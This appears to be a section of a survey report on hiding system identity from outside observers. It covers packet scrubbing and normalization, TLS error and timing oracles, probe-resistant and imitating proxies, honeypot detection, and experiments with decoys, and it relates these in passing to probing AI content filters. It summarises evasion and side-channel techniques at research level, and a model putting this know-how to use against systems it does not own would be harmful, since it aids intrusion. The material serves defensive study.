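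The scrubber ignored clues from applications, such as banners, because each application would need its own treatment. It also could not handle IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypting internet traffic, in tunnel mode. This mode encrypts entire packets and puts them inside new ones, so the scrubber could not read or rewrite the original headers. The scrubber was therefore useless for any machine that let strangers open such a tunnel, though Smart and colleagues thought that machines other than public servers rarely allowed this.

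Clearing the "don't fragment" flag caused a different problem because it interferes with path MTU discovery, which senders use to find the largest packet that a route can carry. The maximum transmission unit (MTU) is the largest packet that a link accepts. The sender sets the flag and starts with large packets. A router that cannot forward one whole has to drop it and report the error, and the sender then tries a smaller size. If the scrubber has cleared the flag, the router splits the packet instead and the sender gets no error report. Smart and colleagues knew that the change was controversial. They observed that a site that hides its systems might also want to hide the capacity of its links, but they let users turn the function off.

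Smart and colleagues also considered administrators who fingerprint their own machines to find known security holes. A scrubber that fooled these administrators would leave the holes open. Scans from the trusted side still work, since traffic that stays inside never goes through the scrubber. For authorized hosts outside, Smart and colleagues suggested allowing them to bypass scrubbing, using a list of permitted addresses or some other form of authentication. They did not report building or testing this, but the idea is fairly simple and might also suit outside testers of AI guards.

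### A normalizer against evasion

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) is mainly about evasion. An intrusion detector checks copies of passing packets for signs of an attack, and an attacker can evade it by sending traffic that the detector and the target interpret differently.

Suppose an attacker wants to send "root", the name of the Unix administrator's account, without the detector recognizing it. The attacker sends two versions of each letter at the same position in the stream: n or r, i or o, c or o, and e or t. As with overlapping fragments, some systems keep the first version and some the second. The attacker can also give some packets a time to live that is long enough to pass the detector but too short to reach the target. The target might therefore receive "root", "nice" or any of 14 other combinations. A detector could try to follow every reading,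 but the number doubles with each ambiguous letter.

The normalizer sits in front of the detector and keeps only the first version of each letter. With the order used in Handley and colleagues' example, the detector and the target both receive "noct".

Handley and colleagues looked for such ambiguities systematically by going through each protocol's header field by field. For every field, they asked what values it could take, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normalizer could do about it, and what harm that would cause. They arrived at 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, 9 for ICMP and 2 for UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without opening a connection. Their program, norm, performed 54 of them. They advised normalizing whatever a device could normalize correctly, even when no attack was known, because this might block an attack that nobody had thought of.

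Hiding identity was a secondary aim for them, but one normalization addressed an information leak. IP gives every packet an identification number, and many systems of the time used a single counter for all their traffic. An outsider who exchanged packets with such a machine could tell from jumps in the count when it was sending packets to someone else. Intruders could use this to scan a third party while making that machine look responsible. The remedy was to encrypt the numbers at the edge of the site, although norm did not yet do so.

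On a PC that cost less than $1,000, norm processed about 101,000 packets a second of ordinary mixed traffic, or 397 Mbps. Copying the same packets without normalizing them ran at about 727,000 a second. Both tests moved packets only within memory, without network cards. Handley and colleagues reasonably extrapolated that a kernel version could keep up with a 100 Mbps link in both directions, but they had not measured this.

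### What rewriting broke

A device can repair or drop malformed packets without harming anyone, but normalizing packets that are legal but ambiguous can break useful tools. The program traceroute, for example, finds the route to a machine by sending packets with a time to live of 1, then 2, then 3. At each step, the router where the counter runs out reports back. A normalizer that raises low values to a safe minimum lets all these packets reach their destination, so the routers inside the site no longer appear. This can help hide the site's layout, but it also makes it harder for an engineer to find a fault.

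| Change | Ambiguity it removes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low time to live | Whether a packet will reach its target | Traceroute, and programs that search for the nearest member of a group |
| Clear "don't fragment" | Whether a smaller link inside will drop the packet | Path MTU discovery |
| Clear the priority bits | Whether a router inside will drop the packet | Priority service, if the site uses it |
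| Remove IP options | How machines inside will act on them | Diagnosis by prescribed routes |
| Forbid window scaling | Which data the target will accept, if the normalizer has restarted | Speed on long, fast connections |

Raising the time to live is also risky because the counter exists to stop packets from circulating forever. If a faulty route leads back through the normalizer, the normalizer may raise the counter again on every pass.

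These changes affected much more than attack traffic. When Handley and colleagues ran norm on 100,000 ordinary packets from a laboratory's internet link, it made 112,308 changes. All but 757 were to IP, mostly raising the time to live and clearing the "don't fragment" flag and the priority bits. They included several of the changes most likely to break something.

Handley and colleagues left each site to decide which changes it could tolerate, but they worried that sites would give up useful protocol features for short-term convenience. They also tried to allow for uses that did not exist yet. If a packet arrives with the reserved bit set, which the standard forbids, norm clears the bit and passes the packet on. Dropping the packet would be just as correct, but if engineers later found a use for the bit, connections that used it would fail altogether.

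This complicates the distinction between incidental and functional signals, because whether a feature is safe to rewrite depends on who else relies on it. The exact time to live makes little difference to a web server as long as the packet arrives, and two competing servers could swap their starting values without any loss. But an engineer running traceroute depends on the field, because traceroute works by varying it.

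A normalizer cannot resolve some ambiguities. TCP lets a sender mark a byte as urgent. If the sender transmits "robot" and marks the b, an application that takes urgent data separately will receive "root", while others will receive "robot". Both results are correct, and the normalizer cannot tell which kind of application is listening. Handley and colleagues did not expect this to matter much in practice, because the protocols they knew of fixed the setting for a whole connection, so the detector would have only two readings to follow.

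### Attacks on the rewriting device

A device in the path of all traffic is itself a target. A passive detector usually fails open, so if an attacker overwhelms it, traffic continues without inspection. The TCP scrubber fails closed, and a normalizer can do the same. This prevents evasion but lets an attacker cut off the whole site.

The TCP scrubber accepted only connections whose handshake it had seen, so starting or restarting it cut every connection already open, even without an attack. Watson and colleagues called this a severe weakness and pointed to a solution from Handley and colleagues. When a packet arrives from outside for a connection that Handley's normalizer has no record of, the normalizer removes the data and forwards the rest as a keep-alive, a message that checks whether a connection is still open. The normalizer creates a record only if the machine inside confirms that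 the connection is open. The sender then retransmits the missing data, as TCP requires.

This does not recover everything. The two ends of a connection may have agreed at the start to multiply their window sizes by some factor, and they never send that factor again. A restarted normalizer cannot reliably work it out, so either the normalizer needs a record saved before the restart or the site has to forbid window scaling, which accounts for the last row of the table.

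An attacker can also try to fill the normalizer's memory with half-open connections or incomplete packets. The design therefore calls for the normalizer, when under attack, to create a connection record only after a machine inside the network has replied, and to discard the oldest fragments when memory runs out. Handley and colleagues tested the incomplete-packet attack by splitting their 100,000 packets into about three million fragments and shuffling them. As they widened the range of the shuffling from 100 packets to 2,000, the rate at which norm could accept fragments fell from 86 to 41 Mbps. At 41 Mbps, a determined attacker could force it to discard some traffic, including legitimate packets.

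### What later firewalls kept

Watson and colleagues hoped that firewall makers would adopt scrubbing, and at least one firewall, pf, includes much of it. Pf is part of OpenBSD, a free Unix system. The pf manual lists options to clear the "don't fragment" flag, enforce a minimum time to live and randomize IP identification numbers. Another option adds a random amount to TCP timestamps, from which an outsider can often work out how long a machine has been running. Pf can also replace weak initial sequence numbers, which protects machines as well as disguising them, because an attacker who can predict the numbers may be able to forge packets. Only fragment reassembly is on by default, and administrators have to choose the rest rule by rule.

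The manual also records side effects. Some systems send file-sharing traffic in fragments that nonetheless carry the "don't fragment" flag, and pf drops these unless the administrator has told it to clear the flag. But other systems give their "don't fragment" packets an identification number of zero, since these packets should never need reassembly. If pf clears the flag and a later router splits such packets, the receiver may be unable to tell which fragments belong to which packet. OpenBSD therefore recommends randomizing the identification numbers whenever the firewall clears the flag. Connections with altered sequence numbers also break when the firewall reboots, because it loses the offsets it used to alter the numbers.

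None of pf's scrubbing options reorders TCP options, although reordering was one of the two steps that had done most to defeat nmap. Reordering does not seem to have become common elsewhere either. If it had, Shamsi and colleagues should have found more mismatches in the 2010 scan, unless the new order happened to match another system's.

Fingerprinting tools adapted as well. Barroso Berrueta (2003), in *A practical approach for defeating Nmap OS-Fingerprinting*, surveyed pf and other defenses and warned that a system that fooled nmap might not fool other tools. One of these, Xprobe, used ICMP requests that were hard to distinguish from the rest of a network's traffic. Another tool, SinFP, was designed to need only two or three standard TCP packets, so a scrubber that drops malformed packets does little against it. SinFP's creator argued that packet normalization and similar measures were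 making nmap's approach obsolete. Fyodor disputed this, and SinFP's creator apologized for the wording, as GomoR (2006) records in *Fyodor, I would like to have your point of vue on SinFP*.

OpenBSD's firewall can also identify operating systems, by comparing the first packet of a connection with a list of fingerprints called *pf.os*. According to a comment in that list, normalized traffic will not match the fingerprint of the system that sent it, and probably will not quite match the firewall's either. That would defeat a tool that needs an exact match, but a tool like Hershel, which scores near misses, could probably still identify the system if only one flag had been altered.

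The list also contains fingerprints for some normalized traffic. OpenBSD versions 3.0 to 4.8 have one entry for ordinary packets and another for packets from a firewall that clears the "don't fragment" flag. The entries differ only in that flag. Both specify a window size of 16,384, a time to live of 64 and the same TCP options in the same order. An observer with this list can recognize OpenBSD either way, and in the second case also learns that a firewall has rewritten the packet.

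## Why did uniform errors, silence and imitation still give systems away?

The scrubbers and normalizers rewrote traffic from machines that weren't designed to hide, but other designers tried to build concealment in from the start. Some gave every failure the same error message, some built servers that never answer strangers, and some imitated a common program. Outsiders got past most of these defenses, usually by measuring something the designers had overlooked or thought too small to matter.

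### Error messages that leaked secrets

TLS has the longest record of response uniformity, which means giving the same visible response to cases that differ internally. Its designers wanted to protect encrypted messages, not to hide which software a server ran, but the problem was similar. An outsider sends an input, the server checks it, and the response must not show which check failed.

In SSL and older versions of its successor, TLS, the client could choose a secret, pad it with random filler to fit a fixed format, and encrypt it with the server's public key using RSA encryption. The server decrypted the message and checked its format. If the format was wrong, many servers sent back an error.

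*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that this error was enough to decrypt a message recorded from someone else's connection. RSA encrypts a message as a number, and an outsider can multiply that number by a chosen factor without knowing it. A correctly formatted number always starts with the same two bytes, so whenever the server accepts an altered message, the outsider learns that the product lies in a narrow range. Each acceptance rules out more candidates until only one is left. Each response gave away only one bit, valid or invalid, and Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million messages for a 1,024-bit key.

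Vaudenay (2002), in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, found a similar leak in the encryption of the data that follows. Many ciphers encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, so the sender fills the last block with padding, and the receiver checks the padding after decrypting. An outsider who can find out whether the padding was valid can recover the message one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values and takes 128 tries on average, so an eight-byte block takes about 8 × 128 = 1,024 tries. Guessing the whole block at once could take up to 256⁸ tries, or about 18 quintillion.

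TLS 1.0 had one error for bad padding and another for a failed integrity check, which tests whether someone has altered the message. SSL 3.0 used the same error for both, but Vaudenay thought it "debatable" whether an outsider could still tell the two failures apart. Vaudenay also doubted that silence would help. Under the IPsec standards, a receiver discards a badly padded message and only logs the error, but an outsider might still learn that the padding was bad from the lack of any further activity.

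### Identical errors at different times

The designers of TLS kept the vulnerable modes and told programmers to hide the cause of each failure. Using the same error message for every failure was not enough. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, skipped the integrity check when the padding was wrong, so its error arrived sooner, just as a firewall's block does because the application never runs. Under TLS 1.1 and 1.2, servers were therefore supposed to do the check anyway and take essentially the same time whether or not the padding was correct.

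This was difficult because a receiver that finds invalid padding cannot tell where the message ends. The standards recommended acting as if there were no padding. According to the standards, this left "a small timing channel" that was not believed to be large enough to exploit.

*Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) exploited a small timing difference in the TLS integrity check, which processes data in 64-byte chunks. The receiver removes valid padding before the check, which leaves less data to process. At certain lengths this saves one chunk, typically less than a microsecond. By repeating the measurement many times from the same local network, AlFardan and Paterson could recover a block of text from OpenSSL with about 8.4 million (2²³) connections. They estimated that an attacker who could also run code in the victim's browser would need only about 8,000 connections for each byte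 of a login cookie. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to their attack, a variant of it, or an older attack.

They also attacked DTLS, a relative of TLS for uses such as voice calls and games. DTLS gave them no error messages to time, so they sent each altered message together with a second message that always draws a reply. Because the server had to finish with the altered message first, the delay before the reply showed how long that had taken. Not responding to the altered message did not protect the server, because it still answered other messages.

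Many servers had not made their visible errors identical. In *The ROBOT Attack* (2018), Böck, Somorovsky and Young reported that Bleichenbacher's leak still affected 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook and PayPal, and products from at least seven vendors. They used the leak to sign a message with Facebook's private key, and they did not need precise timing to do it. Depending on the format of the hidden message, some servers sent an alert twice, reset the connection or let it time out. Others revealed a difference only if the client left out the messages that normally come next. The TLS 1.2 standard had a section on preventing the leak, but Böck and colleagues found the section so complex that the mistakes did not surprise them.

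### How many measurements a small delay takes

An attacker who wants to detect a small difference in response time has to average out the noise, meaning the variation from network congestion and other work on the server. Suppose the attacker times two groups of requests and wants to know whether their average times differ. The number of measurements needed in each group is approximately

*n* ≈ 2((*z*₁ + *z*₂)σ/Δ)²

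Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the true difference between the averages. The value *z*₁ depends on the significance level, the accepted risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and is 1.96 for a risk of 5 percent. The value *z*₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent.

With noise of 10 milliseconds and a difference of 1 millisecond, the term in the outer brackets is 2.8 × 10 / 1 = 28. Its square is 784, and doubling that gives about 1,570 measurements per group. Because the term is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of measurements needed.

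| Difference, with noise of 10 ms | Measurements per group |
|---|---|
| 60 ms | 1 |
| 10 ms | 16 |
| 1 ms | About 1,570 |
| 0.1 ms | About 157,000 |

The top row helps explain why Schmitt and Schinzel rarely needed more than one measurement to recognize a firewall's block.

The formula also shows why random delays are a weak defense. If an operator delays every response by a random time between 0 and 69 milliseconds, the delay has a standard deviation of about 20 milliseconds. The variances of independent noise sources add, so the total standard deviation rises from 10 milliseconds to √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4. The attacker now needs about 7,850 measurements per group, five times as many as before, and users wait about 35 milliseconds longer on average. If the operator instead delayed the faster response by 0.9 milliseconds, reducing the difference from 1 millisecond to 0.1, the attacker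 would need a hundred times the original number of measurements, and no user would wait more than 0.9 milliseconds longer.

The formula assumes independent measurements with well-behaved noise. Real network delays come in bursts and include a few very long ones, which distort averages, so researchers often compare medians or ranks instead. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) used such methods to show that several TLS and encryption libraries still leaked the validity of RSA messages through timing alone, which Kario named the Marvin attack. In one Python library, processing times for valid and invalid messages differed by 7.5 microseconds, and 100 measurements were enough to tell them apart. Decrypting a message this way took a little under four hours on an ordinary desktop computer. The library reported a badly formatted message by raising an exception, Python's way of signaling an error,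 which ran different code from returning a result.

The number of measurements needed to detect a timing difference depends on the ratio of the noise to the difference, as two libraries show. NSS, the library in the Firefox browser, had a timing difference of about 60 nanoseconds after a first repair. OpenSSL's was about half as large, but its response times were much steadier, typically varying by 0.36 microseconds from one sample to the next, compared with 13.7 for NSS. If these figures stand in for σ, NSS would need roughly 370 times as many measurements as OpenSSL. Kario's tests are consistent with a large gap, since 10,000 measurements of each type of message exposed the leak in OpenSSL, while 400,000 did not reliably expose the one in NSS. A server with fast, regular responses is therefore easier to measure than a slow and erratic one.

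NSS also shows how a leak can survive a repair. Successful and failed decryptions originally differed by about 5 microseconds, because one part of the library copied out the decrypted data after a success and returned an error after a failure. Kario suggested returning a made-up message instead of the error. This looks like a successful decryption but produces the wrong keys, so the connection fails later. The change removed nearly 99 percent of the timing difference. Kario attributes the remaining 60 nanoseconds to the library's general-purpose arithmetic, which drops leading zeros and so handles small numbers a little faster.

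Programmers can sometimes remove a leak almost entirely. In GnuTLS, another TLS library, the suspected cause was a call that wrote debugging information to a log. With that call removed, Kario timed 34 million connections for each of 31 types of message and found no timing difference between them, to within about two nanoseconds. But this took a specially tuned machine, good statistics and access to the code, and the result applies only to the version and hardware tested.

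### How TLS 1.3 removed the problem

TLS 1.3, released in 2018, dropped RSA key exchange. It also allows only authenticated encryption, which combines encryption with an integrity check, so a receiver rejects an altered message before looking at its contents. In 2002, Vaudenay had recommended checking integrity first, and Black and Urtubia had argued for authenticated encryption in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*. A server can now report the failure openly, because any alteration makes a message invalid and the outsider who altered it learns nothing from the error.

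The old modes did not disappear at once. Böck and colleagues advised operators to turn off RSA encryption, which by then accounted for about 1 percent of connections at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. However, one discontinued Cisco product supported only that mode and would not get a fix. If a server leaves the old mode on, an attacker may also be able to use it against the server's newer TLS 1.3 connections. Programmers were still fixing leaks after Kario's paper, including one in Mbed TLS, another encryption library, that is recorded in Tenable's *CVE-2024-23170*.

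A content filter cannot fully copy TLS 1.3, which can reject every altered message because honest clients never send one. A filter has to accept some inputs and reject others, so its operator can make the blocks look alike but cannot remove the difference between a block and a pass.

### Servers that never answer strangers

Some operators need to hide that their service exists. People in countries that censor the internet often use proxies, servers elsewhere that fetch blocked pages for them. Censors look for these proxies by connecting to servers they suspect and trying known proxy protocols. Developers responded with probe-resistant proxies, which send nothing until a client proves that it knows a secret.

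*Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies* (Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow, 2020) tested five such protocols, including ones from the anonymity network Tor and the messaging app Telegram, and compared the proxies with 433,286 servers that had appeared in traffic at the University of Colorado. When sent several common kinds of request, 94 percent of those servers returned some data to at least one, even if only an error message. Looking only for silent servers therefore ruled out all but about 26,000 of them.

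The proxies also closed connections at different points than most of the remaining servers did. A proxy usually reads a certain amount of data before checking whether the client knows the secret, and closes the connection if the check fails. The check came after 24 bytes in one protocol, 50 in another and 256 in a third. Each number came from the layout of the protocol's opening message, and few other servers used the same threshold. The proxies also waited different lengths of time before disconnecting a client that had sent too little data.

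Tor's obfs4 protocol used random limits to avoid such a pattern. It closed the connection after 8 to 16 kilobytes of data, or after 30 to 90 seconds. These ranges were unusual too. Frolov and colleagues wrote simple rules for each protocol by hand, and the rule for obfs4 matched only two of the 433,286 servers, neither of which was likely to be a proxy. The rule for a protocol from Psiphon, another tool for getting around censorship, matched eight servers, and Psiphon's developers confirmed that seven were theirs.

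These results show that the rules rarely flag an ordinary server. They are weaker evidence of how many proxies the rules would miss, because the team had only a few examples of most protocols. The 94 percent figure also depends on which servers are counted. In a separate scan of random addresses and ports, only about 1 percent of those that accepted a connection returned any data, largely because many firewalls accept connections for machines that do not exist. The Colorado figure is probably more relevant to a censor who follows up on servers that people are using.

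Telegram's protocol was the exception. Its proxies never replied or closed the connection, but 3,144 of the Colorado servers behaved the same way, and probably few of those, if any, were proxies. For the other protocols, Frolov and colleagues put the share of servers wrongly flagged at no more than 0.001 percent, so a censor checking ten million ordinary servers would block at most 100. At the rate for Telegram's protocol, about 0.7 percent, the censor would block some 73,000.

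Frolov and colleagues recommended that other proxies also keep failed connections open indefinitely. Developers of the other protocols changed their proxies in 2019 so that they no longer closed connections after a fixed amount of data. Only Psiphon's developers adopted the unlimited wait, so the other proxies might still be recognizable by how long they waited before closing a connection.

### Copying another system

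Other developers tried to make their traffic look like something common and harmless. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined three systems that did this. SkypeMorph disguised Tor traffic as a Skype video call, StegoTorus imitated Skype or ordinary web traffic, and CensorSpoofer imitated internet telephone calls.

"The Parrot Is Dead" argues that a convincing copy has to match the original in every respect an observer can check, because a few differences are enough to expose it. The copy has to reproduce the main protocol, any others that normally run alongside it, and the way they affect each other, and it has to react correctly to errors and a poor network. Matching the published standard is not enough, because real programs depart from it in their own ways. A copy therefore has to match one version of one program "down to every last bug", including bugs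 that nobody has discovered yet.

The three systems failed much simpler tests. SkypeMorph and StegoTorus imitated the sizes and timing of Skype's packets but left out a second connection that accompanied every real Skype call. Houmansadr and colleagues then considered versions with a fake second connection. These would still fail, because activity on the real connection jumps when the network loses a few packets, and the fake would not react. A censor could drop a few packets to run this test without annoying many people, since the loss barely disturbs a genuine call.

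StegoTorus's imitation of a web server replayed stored responses. When Houmansadr and colleagues sent it nine kinds of request, it did not answer six of them, and it reported success for a page that did not exist. CensorSpoofer had a problem that its developers could not fix. It made its traffic appear to come from someone else's address, so it never saw the test messages a censor sent to that address and could not answer them.

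Houmansadr and colleagues concluded that a partial imitation is worse than none. Recognizing Tor by its traffic patterns required fairly sophisticated analysis of several connections, while a brief look at one was enough to recognize SkypeMorph. An imperfect imitation of Skype stands out because it does not behave like real Skype and hardly anything else has the same faults.

The evidence comes from three research systems, so it cannot prove that imitation always fails. The argument also depends on how much there is to copy. Skype was complicated, with several connections that affected one another, whereas Telegram's proxies only had to keep a connection open and send nothing, which is easy to copy exactly. Imitation is least promising where the model responds in many different ways and the observer can choose the inputs.

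Further evidence comes from honeypots, which are servers made to look vulnerable so that their owners can study attackers. Many honeypots imitate only part of a real system, because giving intruders a complete one is riskier. Alexander Vetterl and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge examined these partial imitations in *Bitter Harvest* (2018). Most of the honeypots handled the basic protocol with ready-made software libraries, while the servers they imitated used different code. A honeypot with a convincing file system could therefore still give itself away in the first exchange of messages.

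Vetterl and Clayton compared how genuine servers and honeypots responded to many variations of ordinary messages, and picked the messages that separated them best. One packet was then usually enough to tell them apart. At the setting where false alarms and misses were equally common, each occurred about 1.8 percent of the time. In scans of the whole internet, they found 7,605 honeypots across nine different honeypot programs. They did not think small patches would solve the problem, because the differences ran all through the underlying libraries and fixing one would leave many others to detect.

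Houmansadr and colleagues recommended running the real program and hiding the traffic inside it. FreeWave, for example, sends its data as sound through genuine Skype calls, so Skype itself produces the correct reactions to errors and lost packets. Kadianakis (2013), discussing the paper on a Tor mailing list, similarly suggested using a real browser and a real web server to disguise traffic as web browsing. Frolov and Wustrow (2020), in *HTTPT*, later designed a proxy that uses HTTPS, the protocol of most websites, to blend in with ordinary traffic.

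A real Skype call that carries hidden data may still have unusual packet sizes, though detecting them generally requires analyzing large numbers of connections. The hidden traffic also has to fit within what the real program can carry, which may make it slow.

### Random variation

If a system never looks the same twice, an observer cannot identify it simply by checking a list. Browsers have added this kind of random variation to TLS, though mainly for another reason.

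TLS is meant to be extensible, so a client may offer options that a server does not recognize, and the server should ignore them. Some servers and network devices dropped the connection instead, and often nobody noticed until a new option came into use. By then the faulty products were so common that browser makers could not introduce the option without cutting off some users.

David Benjamin of Google designed GREASE ("Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility") to prevent this, and described it in 2020 in RFC 8701, an internet standards document. It reserves a set of meaningless values, and a client inserts some at random among its real options. A server that cannot handle unknown values then fails as soon as someone tests it with an ordinary browser, when its maker can still fix it easily.

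In early 2023, Chrome also began to shuffle the order of its TLS extensions for every connection. With very few exceptions, the order has no meaning in the protocol, but Chrome had always used the same one. Google's engineers wanted to keep other companies' products from depending on that order, which would make Chrome harder to change.

GREASE did little to stop fingerprinting, because its reserved values are public and JA3 leaves them out. Shuffling the extensions was more effective against JA3, since a single Chrome browser now produced a huge number of fingerprints. Fifteen extensions have 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, possible orders, which gives about 40 bits of variation if all are equally likely. But the shuffled order doesn't depend on which program sent the message, and JA4 removes this variation by sorting the list. The set of extensions still helps to identify the browser.

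Averaging many measurements removes much of the effect of a random delay, as the sample-size formula shows. If the variation has a recognizable range or pattern, an observer can use that to identify the system, as Hershel did with the changing delays of Windows Server 2003. Shuffling can also help an observer if only one browser shuffles its extensions on every connection, because anyone who sees two connections from the same client can then make a good guess at which browser it is.

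### Finding a crowd

Random choices can even make a system stand out more. In Frolov and colleagues' data, 82 percent of servers closed an idle connection after one of ten popular waiting times, such as 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A proxy that randomly picked 74 seconds would share that value with only 0.02 percent of servers, leaving it with a very small anonymity set.

Choosing a popular value is safer but not always enough. Many servers in the data closed every connection after exactly 90 seconds, but all of them were on the same part of the network, used the same port and appeared to belong to a Canadian video game developer. Nearly all of another group, which closed connections after three seconds, seemed to belong to the Chandra X-ray Observatory, a space telescope. A proxy elsewhere on the internet that copied either group's timing would still differ from it in several other respects. A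 popular value therefore hides a proxy only if the servers that share it vary in every other respect the observer can see.

A developer who wants to imitate a typical server may also find that none exists. Frolov and colleagues grouped the Colorado servers by the length and timing of their responses and found about 129,000 different patterns. The most common pattern, which came mainly from Cloudflare's servers, covered only 3 percent of the total, and the ten most common covered 13 percent.

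Machines running Windows 95, 98 or NT were better hidden from nmap because so many others ran nearly the same network code. An operator can get this kind of protection by running the same software in the same way as many others, but it can't protect an unusual system like this on its own, however carefully it hides errors or randomizes delays.

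## Did hiding make networks harder to attack?

A machine can be hard to identify and still easy to break into. Smart and colleagues showed that their scrubber defeated nmap, but they counted nmap's wrong guesses about operating systems, not failed break-ins. Other researchers have measured attacks on exposed or simulated networks. But none of the experiments below compared the same machines with their identities hidden and visible, so the evidence on hiding is indirect.

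### The case for hiding

Hiding can make a particular target harder to attack. Beck writes in *Passive-Aggressive Resistance*, a guide for Linux administrators, that an attacker who knows the exact operating system and processor type may need nothing more to attack. An attacker who doesn't know them has to spend time finding out or guess, at the risk of causing the crash that Fyodor mentioned or alerting the owner.

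Hiding may also keep a machine off ready-made lists of targets like the one Fyodor imagined. Attackers no longer have to compile these lists themselves, because the search engines Shodan and Censys index services across the internet. A machine that doesn't reveal which product it runs would not appear in a search for that product, so its owner might have more time to fix a newly found flaw.

Attackers do use these search engines. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) studied the traffic reaching honeypots at five cloud providers in 23 countries. Cloud providers reuse internet addresses, so some honeypots had addresses that once hosted services listed in Shodan or Censys. Those addresses drew seven times as many exploits as addresses that had never hosted a listed service. This is good evidence that being listed attracts attacks, but weaker evidence that hiding a product's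 name reduces them, because a service listed without its product name might draw nearly as many.

### Attackers who do not look first

Disguising a machine makes no difference to an attacker who never checks what it is. Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors to an attack*, measured how common such attackers were. They exposed two computers on a busy university network and analyzed 48 days of traffic. The computers ran Windows 2000 with 25 known flaws left unpatched, according to Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (2005).

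The team checked whether each attack followed a port scan, which looks for open ports, or a vulnerability scan, which looks for services with known flaws. About half followed no scan, 39 percent followed both kinds, and only about 5 percent followed a port scan alone. If these figures are right, disguising the two computers could have affected at most about half of the attacks.

The figures are uncertain, though. Schneier (2005), in *Are Port Scans Precursors to Attack?*, agreed with Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, that the analysis was too simple. The team classified connections by counting packets, but a worm can fit into a single packet, so some apparent port scans may have been attacks. Mislabeling them would make the share of blind attacks look too small. Readers of Schneier's blog added that a careful attacker would scan from one address and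 attack from another, perhaps weeks later. Those attacks would appear blind, which would make the share look too large.

The experiment also provides little evidence about attackers targeting one particular company. The two computers held nothing of special interest, so they mostly attracted people and programs looking for any vulnerable machine. Beck notes that a Linux machine disguised as a Microsoft web server is still in danger if it runs a flawed version of the mail program sendmail, because an automated attack will try the flaw anyway.

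### Professional testers and decoys

Researchers have run better-controlled experiments on misleading attackers, though mostly with decoys. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analyzed the Tularosa study in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021). In that study, professional red teamers, who attack networks with the owner's permission to test them, spent a day exploring a simulated company network.

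Each participant had a separate copy of the network, with 50 real machines. About half the participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but could not be broken into. The organizers told some participants in each group that there might be deception on the network. The table shows how often participants tried EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, against real machines.

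| Decoys | Warned of deception | Participants | EternalBlue alerts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 0.87 |

Participants aimed commands at an average of 22.8 real machines when decoys were present, compared with 32.0 without them. There was evidence that six participants downloaded valuable files when decoys were present, compared with 13 in the groups without decoys, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

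The decoys still worked when participants had been warned about deception. The warning alone hardly changed the number of EternalBlue attempts, but participants who had both the warning and the decoys made the fewest. Some of them searched for the deception, and one wrote of having wasted a lot of time on it. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants.

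These results do not show what hiding alone would achieve. Nothing disguised the real machines, and the decoys doubled the number of machines to explore, which would have left less time for each real one even if they had fooled nobody. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, adds that the network had no live defenders and that participants faced no consequences for easily detected activity. The short time limit probably also made them hastier.

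An earlier trial, which Ferguson-Walter also describes, comes closer to showing what an attacker gains from knowing the product. Three red teamers attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they did not know about the decoys and aimed 83 percent of their exploits at them, though decoys made up only 19 percent of the machines. Before the last attempt, they received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to recognize than they had expected, but they now knew what set off the alarms and avoided detection, though they had to use older, slower methods to do so.

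Knowing the product therefore helped them stay unnoticed but slowed them down. The trial was too small to show how large either effect usually is, and the three had already encountered the decoys in earlier rounds.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Cryptographers plan for opponents learning their designs, while armies hide their defenses. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to explain when each approach is right. He considers how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, for example by teaching them to fix a flaw. This gives four cases.

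| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects, perhaps by telling only some people |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish it |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. How far later attacks resemble the first depends on three conditions:

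- how often an attacker can repeat the attack
- how much the attacker learns from each try
- whether attackers share what they learn

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, illustrates the conditions with a pit covered in leaves. A trespasser who jumps clear of the pit will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Similarly, a hacker can send thousands of probes to a firewall with little effort, see whether any get through, and post the result online.

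Swire thought that secrecy could remain useful for surveillance and intrusion detection even when attacks are frequent, because attackers learn little from each attack. For example, a hidden camera can record many intruders without any of them noticing it.

Defenders can also change a system regularly, so that what attackers have learned about it goes out of date. Swire suggested that software makers might similarly ship many slightly different versions of a program, so that an attack on one copy would not always work on another. But each variation can introduce new faults and may not work properly with other software.

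Some attackers also learn less than others. Swire mentions "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and may not know what to do if a step fails. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly, which would give secrecy some value against unskilled attackers. Swire relied only on interviews and called for systematic research.

Critics questioned whether anyone could apply the model reliably. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004) argues that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire allowed, and warns that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make.

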